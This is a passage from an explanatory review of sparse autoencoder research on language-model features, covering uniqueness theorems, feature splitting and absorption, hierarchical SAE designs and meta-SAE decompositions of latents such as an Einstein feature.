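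Nelson and colleagues proved that this is enough for near-uniqueness if each feature appears in the data at varied strengths and with varied combinations of other features, and if the SAEs reconstruct activations accurately. Any two such SAEs then have nearly the same directions and latent values, and the remaining differences vanish as the reconstruction error goes to zero. On the small language model Pythia-160M, a standard SAE had an average squared deviation from perfect isometry of 0.183. A version with two-way latents and a penalty on such deviations reduced this to 0.114. Both had reconstruction errors of roughly 0.17 to 0.18 on activations of length 1, so they were some way from the limit in which the guarantee becomes exact.

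They also proved that, for some dictionaries, every continuous encoder has another encoder that is equally accurate but turns on different latents for some inputs. Finding the same dictionary twice therefore does not show that the features present in a given activation are unique.

### The most economical dictionary

In October 2026, Peng and colleagues asked whether uniqueness still holds when the size and sparsity of the dictionary can vary. This is closer to the problem researchers face, because they know neither number in advance.

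Peng and colleagues postulate an exact version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which f(x) = Az(x) for every input, with M directions of length 1 and a K-sparse z(x) that has no negative entries. The directions must also satisfy the lower half of the isometry condition, ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖, for some fixed γ > 0 and every 2K-sparse v. They call the M features atomic and require any rival dictionary to meet the same conditions for its own size and sparsity.

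The uniqueness theorem also assumes K-richness. Every set of K features must occur together, with strengths that vary so freely that no finite number of smaller subspaces contains all the resulting vectors. For K = 2, every pair of features, such as "tennis" and "England", must occur together in infinitely many proportions. This is an idealisation, because no finite collection of texts can strictly satisfy it. The number of sets to cover is also very large. With 100,000 features and K = 50, there are more than 10¹⁸⁵ sets of 50 features.

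Under these assumptions, Theorem 1 compares the atomic dictionary with any rival that also reproduces every activation exactly.

| Size of the rival | Fewer than K active | At most K active | Between K and 2K active | 2K or more active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller than M | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | Not ruled out |
| Exactly M | Impossible | Must be the same dictionary | Not ruled out | Not ruled out |
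| Larger than M | Impossible | Not ruled out | Not ruled out | Not ruled out |

No exact dictionary can be sparser than the atomic one, and a smaller exact dictionary must use at least twice as many features on some input. Most of the remaining alternatives are neither sparser nor smaller. They are less economical, but the theorem does not show that they are wrong.

The proof relies on the fact that a finite number of lines can't cover a plane. Suppose K = 2. The sums of "tennis" and "England" fill a plane, and the rival set must describe all of them with pairs of its own directions. Each pair spans a plane, and a finite number of these can cover the original plane only if one of them coincides with it. The same is true of the plane for "tennis" and "cats". The two original planes meet in a single line, the direction for "tennis", so the rival set must have a direction there too. For smaller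 rival sets, Peng and colleagues use Hall's theorem, a result about when each member of one group can be matched with a different member of another. They show that if the rival set uses fewer than 2K features at a time, each atomic feature can be matched with a different feature in the rival set, which therefore can't be smaller.

Peng and colleagues' "sidewalktree" example illustrates the theorem. A dictionary made up of "sidewalktree" and a word that cancels the sidewalk still has two words, but describing a lone tree takes both instead of one, and describing a lone sidewalk would require a third.

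A further theorem strengthens the result for typical directions. For almost every choice of M directions in d dimensions, a smaller exact rival with M′ directions (still more than d) needs at least

1 + (d − 1)(M − M′)/M

active features on some input. In 3,072 dimensions, leaving out a tenth of the directions would require at least 309 features at once, however small K was. Peng and colleagues used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems and verified the results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

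Leask and colleagues' example of coloured shapes shows how the result depends on richness. Suppose every input is one shape of one colour, always at the same strength. A dictionary of three colours and three shapes has K = 2 but is not rich, because "red" never occurs with "blue", and "blue" and "square" never vary in strength. A dictionary of the nine combinations has K = 1 and is rich, because richness at K = 1 only requires that each combination occurs. Theorem 1 therefore applies to the nine combinations, so "blue square" counts as an atomic feature. The six-part dictionary remains a permitted alternative, though it is smaller and uses twice as many features per input.

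If any two of the six features could occur together at independent strengths, the theorem would rule out the nine-part dictionary in favour of the six-part one. Peng and colleagues therefore count a feature as atomic if it belongs to the most economical exact description of the data, even if it can be divided further. Leask and colleagues require an atomic part to be indivisible.

### Dictionaries that are too small

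A real SAE probably has fewer latents than the network has features, and it reconstructs activations only approximately. Theorem 2, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, covers this case. It concerns a dictionary of m < M directions that allows K of them to be active and has an average error within a constant factor of the best possible.

Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all but the m most common features. Peng and colleagues call T(m) the tail mass. The dictionary recovers feature i if

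pᵢ ≥ C · T(m),

where the constant C does not depend on m or M. Recovery means that one learned direction points almost the same way as the true one, and that its latent is active on almost the same inputs.

The reason is that misrepresenting a common feature causes errors on a large share of inputs. A dictionary of the m most common features makes errors only on inputs that contain one of the others, so its average error is at most proportional to T(m). A learned dictionary of comparable quality can't have a much larger average error, so it can't misrepresent a common feature. If T(m) were 0.001 and C were 10, for example, every feature present in at least 1% of inputs would have to be represented correctly. Enlarging the dictionary lowers T(m) and extends this guarantee to rarer features, so the dictionary should gain features roughly in order of how common they are.

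The theorem gives only a weak guarantee in practice. If the share of inputs in which a feature is active falls with the square of its rank, the number of features the theorem guarantees will be recovered grows only with the square root of m, so a dictionary 100 times as large guarantees ten times as many. The constant is also enormous. Even for K = 8, the proof gives a value above 10¹⁹⁰, so the tail would have to be practically nonexistent. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is not tight. They trained SAEs on artificial data with 4,096 known features in 512 dimensions, eight active at a time, and the SAEs recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees. The theorem is better evidence for the order in which features should appear than for how many a given SAE has found.

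It also requires that whenever one feature is active, any other given feature has at least some fixed chance of being inactive, and that the features' strengths vary freely. If a tree and a sidewalk always appeared together, no method could identify their separate directions from the activations alone. If their strengths varied independently, the data would determine the plane that the two directions span, but other pairs of directions in that plane would fit equally well. If their strengths also rose and fell together, only the combined direction would be visible.

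If the recovery principle holds, SAEs that differ in size or training text should share many features. Peng and colleagues found considerable overlap in both cases.

### Parents and children

Many concepts break the requirement that features sometimes occur apart. In a simple world of household animals, every dog is a pet, so "dog" never occurs without "pet". Theorem 3 extends the recovery principle to families of one parent feature and two children, where the parent is active whenever a child is and exactly one child is active at a time. Since each family needs three directions, the condition becomes pᵢ ≥ C · T(⌊m/3⌋), where pᵢ is now the share of inputs that contain family i and the tail consists of the remaining families. When this condition holds, the dictionary has separate latents for the parent and each child, and each latent is active on almost exactly the right inputs.

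Theorem 3 does not promise to recover the directions, and an identity shows why. Let i be the parent and j the child. For any λ of zero or more,

zᵢaᵢ + zⱼaⱼ = (zᵢ + λzⱼ)aᵢ + zⱼ(aⱼ − λaᵢ).

Suppose "pet" has the direction (1, 0) and "dog" has the direction (0, 1), and an input contains them at strengths 1 and 2. The activation is (1, 2). With λ = 0.5, "pet" keeps its direction but its strength becomes 2, while "dog" keeps its strength of 2 but its direction becomes (−0.5, 1). The sum is still (1, 2). Rescaling the new direction to length 1 only changes the units of its strength.

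Both versions use two features and avoid negative strengths. They also identify "pet" and "dog" as present on the same inputs, because "pet" is always present when "dog" is. But they use different directions to represent "dog", so researchers who add that direction to an activation to change the network's behaviour would get different activations from the two versions. For features in a hierarchy, the theory can determine when a feature is active without determining the direction that represents it.

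### Which features a sparse dictionary can keep

Peng and colleagues assume that true features generated the data and ask whether a dictionary recovers them. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) asks which latents an optimal dictionary can contain, without assuming how the data arose. The paper analyzes the common objective that adds a penalty on the sum of the latent values to the reconstruction error. If a small change to the latents would lower this total, the dictionary is not optimal, and ideal training would continue.

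If two latents in an optimal dictionary have directions with cosine similarity c, then −c must lie between the lowest and highest values that a/m − 1 takes on inputs where the first latent is off. Here a is the second latent's value and m is its average over all inputs. The quantity a/m − 1 is −1 when the second latent is off and positive when its value is above average.

Independent, sparse features pass easily, since each can be off or strongly active while the other is off. Mutually exclusive categories, such as "mammal" and "fish", also pass for any choice of directions if each input has at least a 50% chance of belonging to none of them.

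Parent–child pairs, such as "dog" and "labrador", fail the condition. When "dog" is off, "labrador" is always off, so the only value is −1. The condition then requires c = 1, so the two latents must have the same direction. If their directions differ, the dictionary is not optimal.

Suppose a labrador's activation contains two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "dog" and one for "labrador", each at strength 1. If each direction has its own latent, the penalty applies to a total strength of 2. A single latent that points midway between them can reconstruct the same activation at strength √2, or about 1.41. The dictionary therefore reduces the penalty by using a combined latent for labradors and keeping the "dog" latent for other dogs. Researchers call this feature absorption, and it means the "dog" latent fails to respond to some dogs.

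Replacing two latents that describe one activation with a single latent can give the same saving, because the sum of two vectors is never longer than their combined lengths. In a wide enough dictionary, an optimal solution gives each distinct ray of data from a central point its own latent. Splitting in this setting therefore stops only when there are no more rays to separate, though the widths that Dorrell's proof allows for are unrealistically large.

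This is consistent with Theorem 3 because the two results concern different objectives. Peng and colleagues limit how many latents can be active but don't penalize how strongly they activate, so if a dictionary has room for both "dog" and "labrador", merging them doesn't improve the objective. Dorrell's objective does penalize activation strength, so merging always improves it. Whether the general "dog" latent survives therefore depends on the penalty researchers choose, even for the same network and activations. This makes the absence of that latent from an SAE poor evidence that the network lacks the feature.

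Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on an SAE for one layer of GPT-2 and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents. Violations appeared when the same SAE processed French, German or computer code, and they tended to occur in pairs where one latent was active only when the other was. The theory seems to describe trained SAEs, at least on familiar data. Dorrell notes that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and that the analysis leaves out the limitations of any particular encoder.

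### From a unique dictionary to a part of the network

All the uniqueness theorems are conditional. Peng and colleagues point out that Theorem 1 does not prove that atomic features exist, and that someone could take its strong conclusion as a reason to doubt the linear representation hypothesis. They treat the postulate as a scientific hypothesis and test its predictions. So far they have tested them on embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, and they suggest residual streams as a next step.

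A stable dictionary would not by itself confirm the postulate. Nelson and colleagues picture activations as lying on curved surfaces, which an SAE approximates with flat patches, as flat tiles can cover a dome. Their theorem gives conditions under which every SAE finds nearly the same patches. The patches could then be unique even though the surface is smooth and has no joints between them. Nelson and colleagues therefore define uniqueness as agreement between training runs, which researchers can measure, and distinguish it from the recovery of true concepts, which researchers can't check without already knowing the concepts.

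Even if the postulate is true, it concerns only what a layer contains, and later layers may not use every feature. The same mathematics applies to any sparse data, and engineers have long used dictionary learning to compress images. A unique dictionary for a set of photographs would reveal regularities in the pictures, but its entries would not be parts of the camera. To show that a unique direction is part of a network's mechanism, researchers also need evidence that the network's later computations depend on it.

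## Experiments that enlarge the feature dictionary

If a network has a fixed set of basic features, a larger dictionary should keep the ones a smaller dictionary found and add rarer ones, as the recovery principle predicts. If it doesn't, a larger dictionary may only divide the same material more finely, and this division may continue however large the dictionary gets. Researchers have tried to find out which happens by training SAEs of different sizes on the same network and comparing their latents.

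### Splitting and new features

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a very small language model. In a dictionary of 512 latents, one responded to base64, a code that writes computer data as letters and digits. In a dictionary of 4,096, three latents replaced it. Leask and colleagues recount that one responded to letters in base64 text, another to digits, and the third to base64 that encodes ordinary ASCII characters. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting, but still conjectured that a large enough dictionary might contain the network's "true features".

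In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million latents on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. A smaller dictionary had a broad latent for San Francisco, while the largest had separate latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, Alcatraz and the Presidio, which looks like more splitting. But a larger dictionary also had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent at all.

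### Stitching two dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues developed a way to distinguish latents that add new information from latents that divide existing information more finely. An SAE's output is a sum of contributions from its latents, so researchers can add a latent from one SAE to another's output and see how the reconstruction error changes. Suppose an activation is (3, 1) and a small SAE reconstructs it as (3, 0), giving a squared error of 1. Adding a latent from a larger SAE that contributes (0, 1) reduces the error to 0. Adding one that contributes (3, 0) repeats what the small SAE already has and raises the error to 10.

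Leask and colleagues call a larger SAE's latents "novel" if they supply information the smaller SAE is missing, and "reconstruction latents" if they overlap with latents it already has. Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted latents by direction. A latent counts as novel if its cosine similarity with every direction in the smaller dictionary is below a cut-off. They set the cut-off at 0.7 for GPT-2, after checking which latents reduced the error when added, and at 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B. Their procedure, SAE stitching, turns a small SAE into a larger one by first inserting the novel latents and then swapping groups of old latents for the reconstruction latents that resemble them.

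Of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768 latents. Adding all 657 to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%. The larger SAE's error was 18% lower than the smaller one's, so information missing from the smaller SAE accounted for roughly half of the difference. One of the 657 latents responds to the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity with the closest directions in the smaller SAE is only about 0.3. When this latent is active, the smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher than usual, compared with 0.29 for the larger SAE.

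Chance differences between training runs can explain only a small part of this. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a close counterpart. *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes*, an earlier version of their work, also found both kinds of latent in another model, Pythia-410M.

The smaller dictionaries therefore omit some information and describe other information coarsely. There is no sign that the largest dictionary is complete. The error fell with every doubling in size, from 2.72 at 768 latents to 1.14 at 98,304, and the last doubling still reduced it by 6%.

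A dictionary with too few latents has to leave some features out, so incompleteness alone is not evidence against basic features. The reconstruction latents are a bigger problem for the idea. Swapping them in usually reduced the number of active latents, which suggests that the larger SAE expresses similar information with fewer parts at a time. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether these swaps also reduced the error. Some of these latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, much as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square", so enlarging the dictionary had apparently combined parts as well as dividing them.

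Leask and colleagues advised researchers to try several dictionary sizes and keep the one that suits their task. In their tests, a single latent's accuracy at identifying a property such as the sentiment of a review did not consistently rise or fall with dictionary size.

### Absorption

Some splitting is harmless. One SAE for Gemma 2 2B, for example, has a latent for words that begin with a capital "L" and another for words that begin with a small "l", and using both captures all the L-words. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied feature absorption, which is harder to repair because the broad latent remains but doesn't respond to some of the inputs it should.

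In one experiment, researchers gave a model two examples of words with their first letters and asked for the first letter of another word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property directly from the activations, and looked for the sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent that best matched it. None of the SAEs identified first letters as well as the probes did.

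One SAE had a latent for "starts with S" that responded to most S-words but not to "short". A different latent, which responds to "short" and "SHORT", was active instead. Its direction contains about a fifth as much of the S direction as the main S latent's does. But it activated about five times as strongly on this word, so it contributed a similar amount of S to the reconstruction.

The network uses that small component. When the researchers switched off the "short" latent, the model's preference for the letter S dropped far more than when they switched off any other latent. When they first removed the S component from the latent's direction, switching off the latent had no significant effect. The network had represented the first letter of "short", but the SAE's "starts with S" latent did not capture it.

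As with dogs and labradors, using one latent for two features that occur together lowers an SAE's sparsity penalty. In an artificial test with four perpendicular features, an SAE recovered all four if they occurred independently. If one feature appeared only alongside another, the latent for the narrower feature absorbed the broader feature's direction, and the latent for the broader feature stopped responding when both were present.

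Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it counts a case only when the main latent does not activate at all and one other latent clearly replaces it. If absorption kept growing with width, no dictionary would contain both an intact "starts with S" latent and an intact "short" latent.

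### Features that persist

Peng and colleagues predicted the opposite. They trained SAEs on about 90 million embeddings from each of two models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. Dictionary sizes ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents, each double the previous one, and the number of active latents rose with size from 32 to 128. They matched directions one-to-one across dictionaries, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and called a direction persistent if it had a match at every larger size.

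In dictionaries of 4,096 directions, 72.6% of the directions for the Gemini model and 69.4% for Nemotron were persistent, with matches at all five larger sizes. The percentages were lower for other dictionaries and usually fell when the researchers replaced the smaller SAE with one that allowed 128 active latents.

| Latents in the smaller SAE | Active latents | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron |
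|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 512 | 128 | 43.2% | 41.0% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 4,096 | 128 | 58.7% | 63.6% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 48.5% | 38.9% |
| 32,768 | 128 | 39.3% | 41.5% |

Fewer than half of the directions in the dictionary of 32,768 persisted, even though they had to match directions in only two larger dictionaries. This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees recovery only for common features. Persistent features tended to be more common. At the three largest sizes for which the test was possible, a randomly chosen persistent feature was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80% to 92% of the time.

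Larger SAEs also kept about as many broad latents as smaller ones, and added narrow ones. Peng and colleagues contrast this with k-means, a standard method that sorts texts into a chosen number of groups. Its groups became smaller as their number grew. The difference arises partly because k-means puts each text in exactly one group, so adding groups makes them smaller on average, whereas an SAE can describe a text with both a broad latent and a narrow one.

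Peng and colleagues measured how much of a small dictionary survives in a larger one, so their results are compatible with Leask and colleagues' finding that many of a large dictionary's latents are novel. A dictionary of 8,192 directions could keep all 4,096 from a smaller one and still be half new.

Peng and colleagues' simulations with 4,096 known features provide a benchmark for the 70% figure. When the SAEs allowed the right number of latents to be active, 94% to 96% of latents persisted, judged by whether they were active on the same inputs, with a threshold of 0.8. The same kind of comparison on the real dictionaries of 4,096, with a looser threshold of 0.7, gave 60% and 66%. The embeddings behave somewhat like the simulated data, but much less neatly.

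### Parents that disappear and return

The theory makes a bolder prediction about hierarchies. A broad parent feature may disappear into its children as the dictionary grows, but it should come back once the dictionary is large enough. Peng and colleagues tested this with labels that people had already organised into hierarchies:

- 200,000 English words, by their first letter and first two letters
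- about 69,000 cities, by country and continent
- about 123,000 species, by their place in the biological classification

For each label, the researchers chose the single latent that identified it best on half of the data, and scored that latent on the other half. One of the two largest dictionaries had the highest average score at every level of all three hierarchies. No SAE reliably detected a city's continent from its name alone, so the researchers embedded questions such as which continent the city is in.

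Words that begin with "a" show the disappearance and return most clearly. For each beginning, the table gives the share of words on which the best latent for "a" was active in the Gemini model.

| Latents | Active latents | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

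In the dictionary with 2,048 latents, the latent for "a" missed most words beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as", which now had their own latents. The dictionary with 131,072 latents had some for the two-letter beginnings and one for "a" as a whole. Peng and colleagues call this mesoscale feature splitting because it affects dictionaries of intermediate size.

However, the number of active latents rose with SAE size. When Peng and colleagues also allowed the smaller SAEs 128 active latents, the dip disappeared. They concluded that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents. This supports the case for basic features, because it suggests that splitting is a fault of the SAE. But it also weakens the claim that increasing the size restored the lost parent feature.

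This evidence all comes from embeddings, which are a model's final output, whereas the absorption experiments used activations from inside a network. The persistent features are therefore regularities in these models' outputs, and have not yet been shown to be part of how the models compute those outputs.

### Atoms and molecules

Peng and colleagues explain splitting by analogy with chemistry. They call a latent a molecule if its direction mixes several atomic directions. An example with three perpendicular directions of length 1, for "pet", "dog" and "cat", shows how molecules arise. Half of the inputs are a pet dog, (1, 1, 0), and half are a pet cat, (1, 0, 1). Each input has a squared length of 2, and the SAE has no bias terms.

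- With one latent, the best direction is proportional to (1, 0.5, 0.5). The SAE returns (1, 0.5, 0.5) for both inputs, which gets "pet" right and is off by 0.5 on both "dog" and "cat". The squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, out of 2. The latent is active on every pet.
- With two latents, one can point along (1, 1, 0) and the other along (1, 0, 1). Both inputs come out perfectly and each needs only one active latent. But no latent is active on both inputs, so "pet" has disappeared.
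- With three latents, the SAE can use "pet", "dog" and "cat" themselves. Reconstruction is again perfect, each input needs two active latents, and "pet" is back.

Two latents already fit these two inputs perfectly, so the third is unnecessary. A third becomes useful when the strengths vary. Suppose one input is (2, 1, 0), a dog with a stronger "pet" component. The latent for pet dogs can get no closer than (1.5, 1.5, 0), an error of 0.5, whereas separate latents for "pet" and "dog" fit the input exactly.

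The SAE must also allow two latents to be active at once. If it allows only one, a third latent is more useful as another mixture, such as one along (2, 1, 0), and enlarging the dictionary keeps adding mixtures without ever recovering "pet". The parent therefore returns only if the dictionary has enough latents, enough of them can be active together, and the data vary enough to make it useful to represent the parts separately.

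Trained SAEs contain latents that fit this description. In the 2,048-latent dictionary, the "ab" direction was approximately 0.85 times the largest dictionary's "ab" direction plus 0.36 times its "a" direction. Mixtures that share a component should point in similar directions. Latents for different "a" beginnings did so in the 32,768-latent dictionary, where their median cosine similarity was 0.144. In the largest dictionary the median was 0.008, so these latents were typically almost perpendicular.

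Some latents may also respond to unrelated things because they are molecules. One latent in the dictionary of 4,096 responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers franchise. The largest dictionary had a separate latent for each, but rebuilding the original latent closely took 17 of that dictionary's directions, not just three.

In these comparisons, Peng and colleagues use the largest dictionary's latents as stand-ins for the atoms. This assumes that none of those latents is a molecule, but a dictionary twice the size might reveal that some of them are mixtures too.

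The pet example also shows how loose a threshold of 0.7 is. The single latent along (1, 0.5, 0.5) has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the latent for pet dogs and 0.82 with the latent for "pet", so it would count as persistent across all three dictionaries. Yet it is a mixture of three atoms, while the latent for pet dogs is a mixture of two and the latent for "pet" is a single atom. A direction's persistence shows that larger dictionaries contain a similar direction, which could be a different combination of the same atoms.

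### The wrong number of active latents

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied what happens when an SAE allows too few or too many active latents. They made artificial activations from 50 perpendicular features whose firing was correlated, with 11 active on average. An SAE that allowed 11 active latents recovered every feature. One that allowed 18 recovered many features but mixed others together. In one that allowed 5, every latent was a mixture of features.

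Training won't correct this, because the mixtures reconstruct the data better. With 5 active latents, the SAE had an error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the 50 true features had an error of 4.88. In a smaller experiment, the researchers started an SAE at the true features but allowed it 1.8 active latents on average instead of the correct 2, and training moved it away from them. Researchers commonly compare SAEs by their error at a given sparsity, and here that comparison would lead them to reject the dictionary of true features.

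The mixtures depend on which features occur together. A latent for one feature includes some of another if the two often appear together, and a negative amount of it if they rarely do. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might include a negative amount of a Harry Potter feature, only because the two rarely appear together.

Nobody knows the right number of active latents for a real network. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proposed estimating it from the average overlap between directions in the dictionary, since directions that mix several features tend to have some of those features in common. In the artificial data, the overlap was lowest at the correct value of 11. In dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap rose sharply when fewer than about 200 latents were active. Small groups of latents also identified known concepts best when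 about 200 latents were active.

Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries had about 35 to 44, and the SAE that failed to register the S in "short" had 59. The right number for GPT-2 may differ, but some of the combined latents that Leask and colleagues found could well result from the number of active latents they used. The novel latents are harder to explain this way because they supplied information that the smaller dictionary lacked.

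The estimate of 200 is rough. For one layer of Gemma, the overlap stayed low over a wide range of values, so the method is better at ruling out values that are far too low than at finding the best one. Chanin and colleagues found that latents for first letters in the same model worked best when roughly 25 to 100 latents were active, though they warned against treating this as an optimum. At 750 active latents, the newer study found signs that some latents had become purer and others more mixed. Any one setting may be too strict for some features and too loose for others, in which case no setting would give a clean dictionary.

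### Dictionaries with a built-in hierarchy

Another way to test whether splitting is an artefact is to change the training objective and see whether the broad features survive. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders (2025)* introduced SAEs named after Russian nesting dolls. The researcher chooses several sizes, m₁ < m₂ < … < m_n, and the SAE has to rebuild each activation h using only its first m₁ latents, then its first m₂, and so on. Leaving aside other terms, training reduces the sum

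‖h − ĥ₁‖² + ‖h − ĥ₂‖² + … + ‖h − ĥ_n‖²,

where ĥᵢ is the reconstruction from the first mᵢ latents. Absorption now has a cost. If "starts with S" is among the early latents and "short" is not, the early latents have to account for the S in "short" without help. *From Flat to Hierarchical (2025)* explains that this encourages early latents to remain general and later ones to specialise.

The early latents need not be atoms, though. Suppose the sizes are one and three in the pets example. If the first latent is "pet" itself, the error is 1 with one latent and 0 with three, for a total of 1. If the first latent is the mixture along (1, 0.5, 0.5), the error with one latent is 0.5. The other two latents can then supply the differences, (0, 0.5, −0.5) for dogs and (0, −0.5, 0.5) for cats, so the error with three is 0 and the total is 0.5. The mixture therefore scores better on the nested objective.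 The objective guarantees a latent that is active on every pet, but that latent's direction represents an average pet.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the performance of Matryoshka SAEs on tasks such as removing a chosen concept holds steady or improves as the dictionary grows. It also cautions that the features may differ between training runs or sparsity levels.

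*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. A latent can have a parent, in which case it can be active only when the parent is. On GPT-2, with about 24,000 latents, Tree and Matryoshka SAEs showed less splitting and absorption than an ordinary SAE. A matching-pursuit SAE, which selects its latents one after another, reconstructed the activations most accurately but did worse than the ordinary SAE on both problems.

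In these comparisons, the amount of splitting depends on the training method even when the network and dictionary size stay the same. But because the designs reward or impose parent features, the comparisons can't show that the network has a separate part for each one.

Cao and colleagues also found that latents can easily appear to form a hierarchy when they don't. Researchers usually call one latent the parent of another if it is active whenever the other is. By this test, a latent for time words such as "today" and "morning" was the parent of a latent for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", even though it was only faintly active on those words. Cao and colleagues therefore also require both latents to point towards the child's concept, which they locate with a probe. Even in their own SAE, some pairs fail this requirement, and many latents are never active.

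Their criticism is relevant to another result from Peng and colleagues, who extracted 114,762 parent–child pairs from their largest Gemini dictionary, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. They ignored very weak activations and excluded parents that were active almost everywhere, which should remove many false pairs. But they selected the pairs based on when the latents were active and did not test the latents' directions.

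### A test with known features

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, set out to map the conditions under which SAEs recover features, merge them or split them. The artificial data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, with an average of up to about eight active at a time. Plascencia varied the share of features that came in parent–child pairs, the strength of the sparsity penalty and the dictionary size. One might expect SAEs to recover features cleanly when none are nested and to merge them when many are.

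In 200 training runs, no SAE recovered the full set of features, and none had a latent that met the definition of a merger. Another 3,300 runs with a more common training procedure gave the same result. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but in every condition of the first 200 runs, fewer than 4% of the features on average were matched by a latent of their own at a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. The latents were also active 10 to 28 times as often as the true features. Nesting more of the features had little effect.

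SAEs did much better in Peng and colleagues' simulations, which had eight times as many dimensions and a fixed limit on active latents instead of a penalty. Plascencia's result is therefore a poor guide to how often SAEs for language models fail this way, but it shows that an SAE can have a very low error and still miss nearly every true feature.

In Plascencia's experiments, splitting occurred only in dictionaries of 512 latents, twice the number of true features, and only in a minority of runs. In these cases, two latents pointed almost exactly along the same feature, which is closer to duplication than to the division of base64 into letters and digits. The data contained no finer features to separate, so finding two latents where a smaller dictionary had one does not by itself show that a feature has parts.

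## Experiments that take single features apart

A latent that appears in every larger dictionary could still have parts, so Leask and colleagues tried to divide individual latents. A latent's direction is a list of numbers, like an activation, so a second SAE can learn to rebuild it from a smaller dictionary. They called the second SAE a meta-SAE and its dictionary entries meta-latents.

### Meta-SAEs

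The researchers trained a meta-SAE only on the 49,152 directions from one of their GPT-2 dictionaries, not on text or activations. It had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. These reconstructions explained 55.47% of the variance in the directions.

Three of the researchers, Bart, Michael and Patrick, had already described the method in a forum post, *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*. Their main example is a latent that responds to mentions of Albert Einstein. The table shows the six meta-latents that rebuild it, with their strengths. It also shows the latents closest to it in a dictionary of 3,072 latents and in the original dictionary, with their cosine similarities.

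| Meta-latents | Closest in the dictionary of 3,072 | Closest in the dictionary of 49,152 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and scientists (0.31) | Economics, mathematics or physics (0.39) | "Physics" (0.50) |
| Prominent figures (0.30) | Science and scientists (0.39) | Famous scientists and philosophers (0.49) |
| Space and astronomy (0.25) | Prominent figures (0.37) | "Astronomer" (0.47) |
| German names and words (0.21) | Germany or Germans (0.31) | Edison (0.47) |
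| Electricity and energy (0.20) | Astronomical terms (0.30) | Famous writers and philosophers (0.45) |
| Words starting with "E" (0.19) | Wikileaks, Airbnb and other organisations (0.29) | "Scientist" (0.43) |

The six meta-latents are easy to recognise, but they leave out much of the Einstein direction. If their directions were perpendicular, their strengths would account for only about 37% of its squared length. Bart and colleagues say the rest may represent something unique to Einstein or may divide further.

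Other decompositions are more uneven. A latent for rugby divides into sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, words starting with "R", and activities in general. One for the Android operating system divides into mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities. The most common meta-latent, active on 2% of the latents, has no clear meaning.

To check whether the pieces matched the latents more generally, Leask and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, describe both. They then gave it the descriptions of a latent's pieces and asked it to pick that latent from five candidates. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing.

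The meta-latents also resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from a small SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE became only slightly less accurate. The meta-SAE therefore finds in a large dictionary much of what a small SAE finds in the activations. But the two methods group the large dictionary's latents differently. Bart and colleagues linked latents that shared a meta-latent, then separately linked those that were close to the same latent in the dictionary of 3,072. Only about 29% of the links coincided.

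### Overlap without parts

Leask and colleagues concluded that the latents of large SAEs are often not atomic. According to the forum post, mentions of Einstein nearly always involve physics, fame and Germany, so the sparsest solution is one latent that includes all of them. On this account, GPT-2 represents these concepts separately and the SAE combines them.

The same decomposition could arise if GPT-2 had a single Einstein feature whose direction was close to those of related features. Garg and colleagues give an example in which "cat" is written as (1, 0) and "happy" as (1, 1). A meta-SAE with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) would reconstruct "happy" perfectly as "cat" plus something else, even though being a cat is not part of being happy and the network can still read the two features separately.

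Edison's place in the table also shows that similar things can have similar directions even when neither is built from the other. The Edison latent is closer to the Einstein latent than any latent in the small dictionary is. The two men have a lot in common, but Edison is not a part of Einstein.

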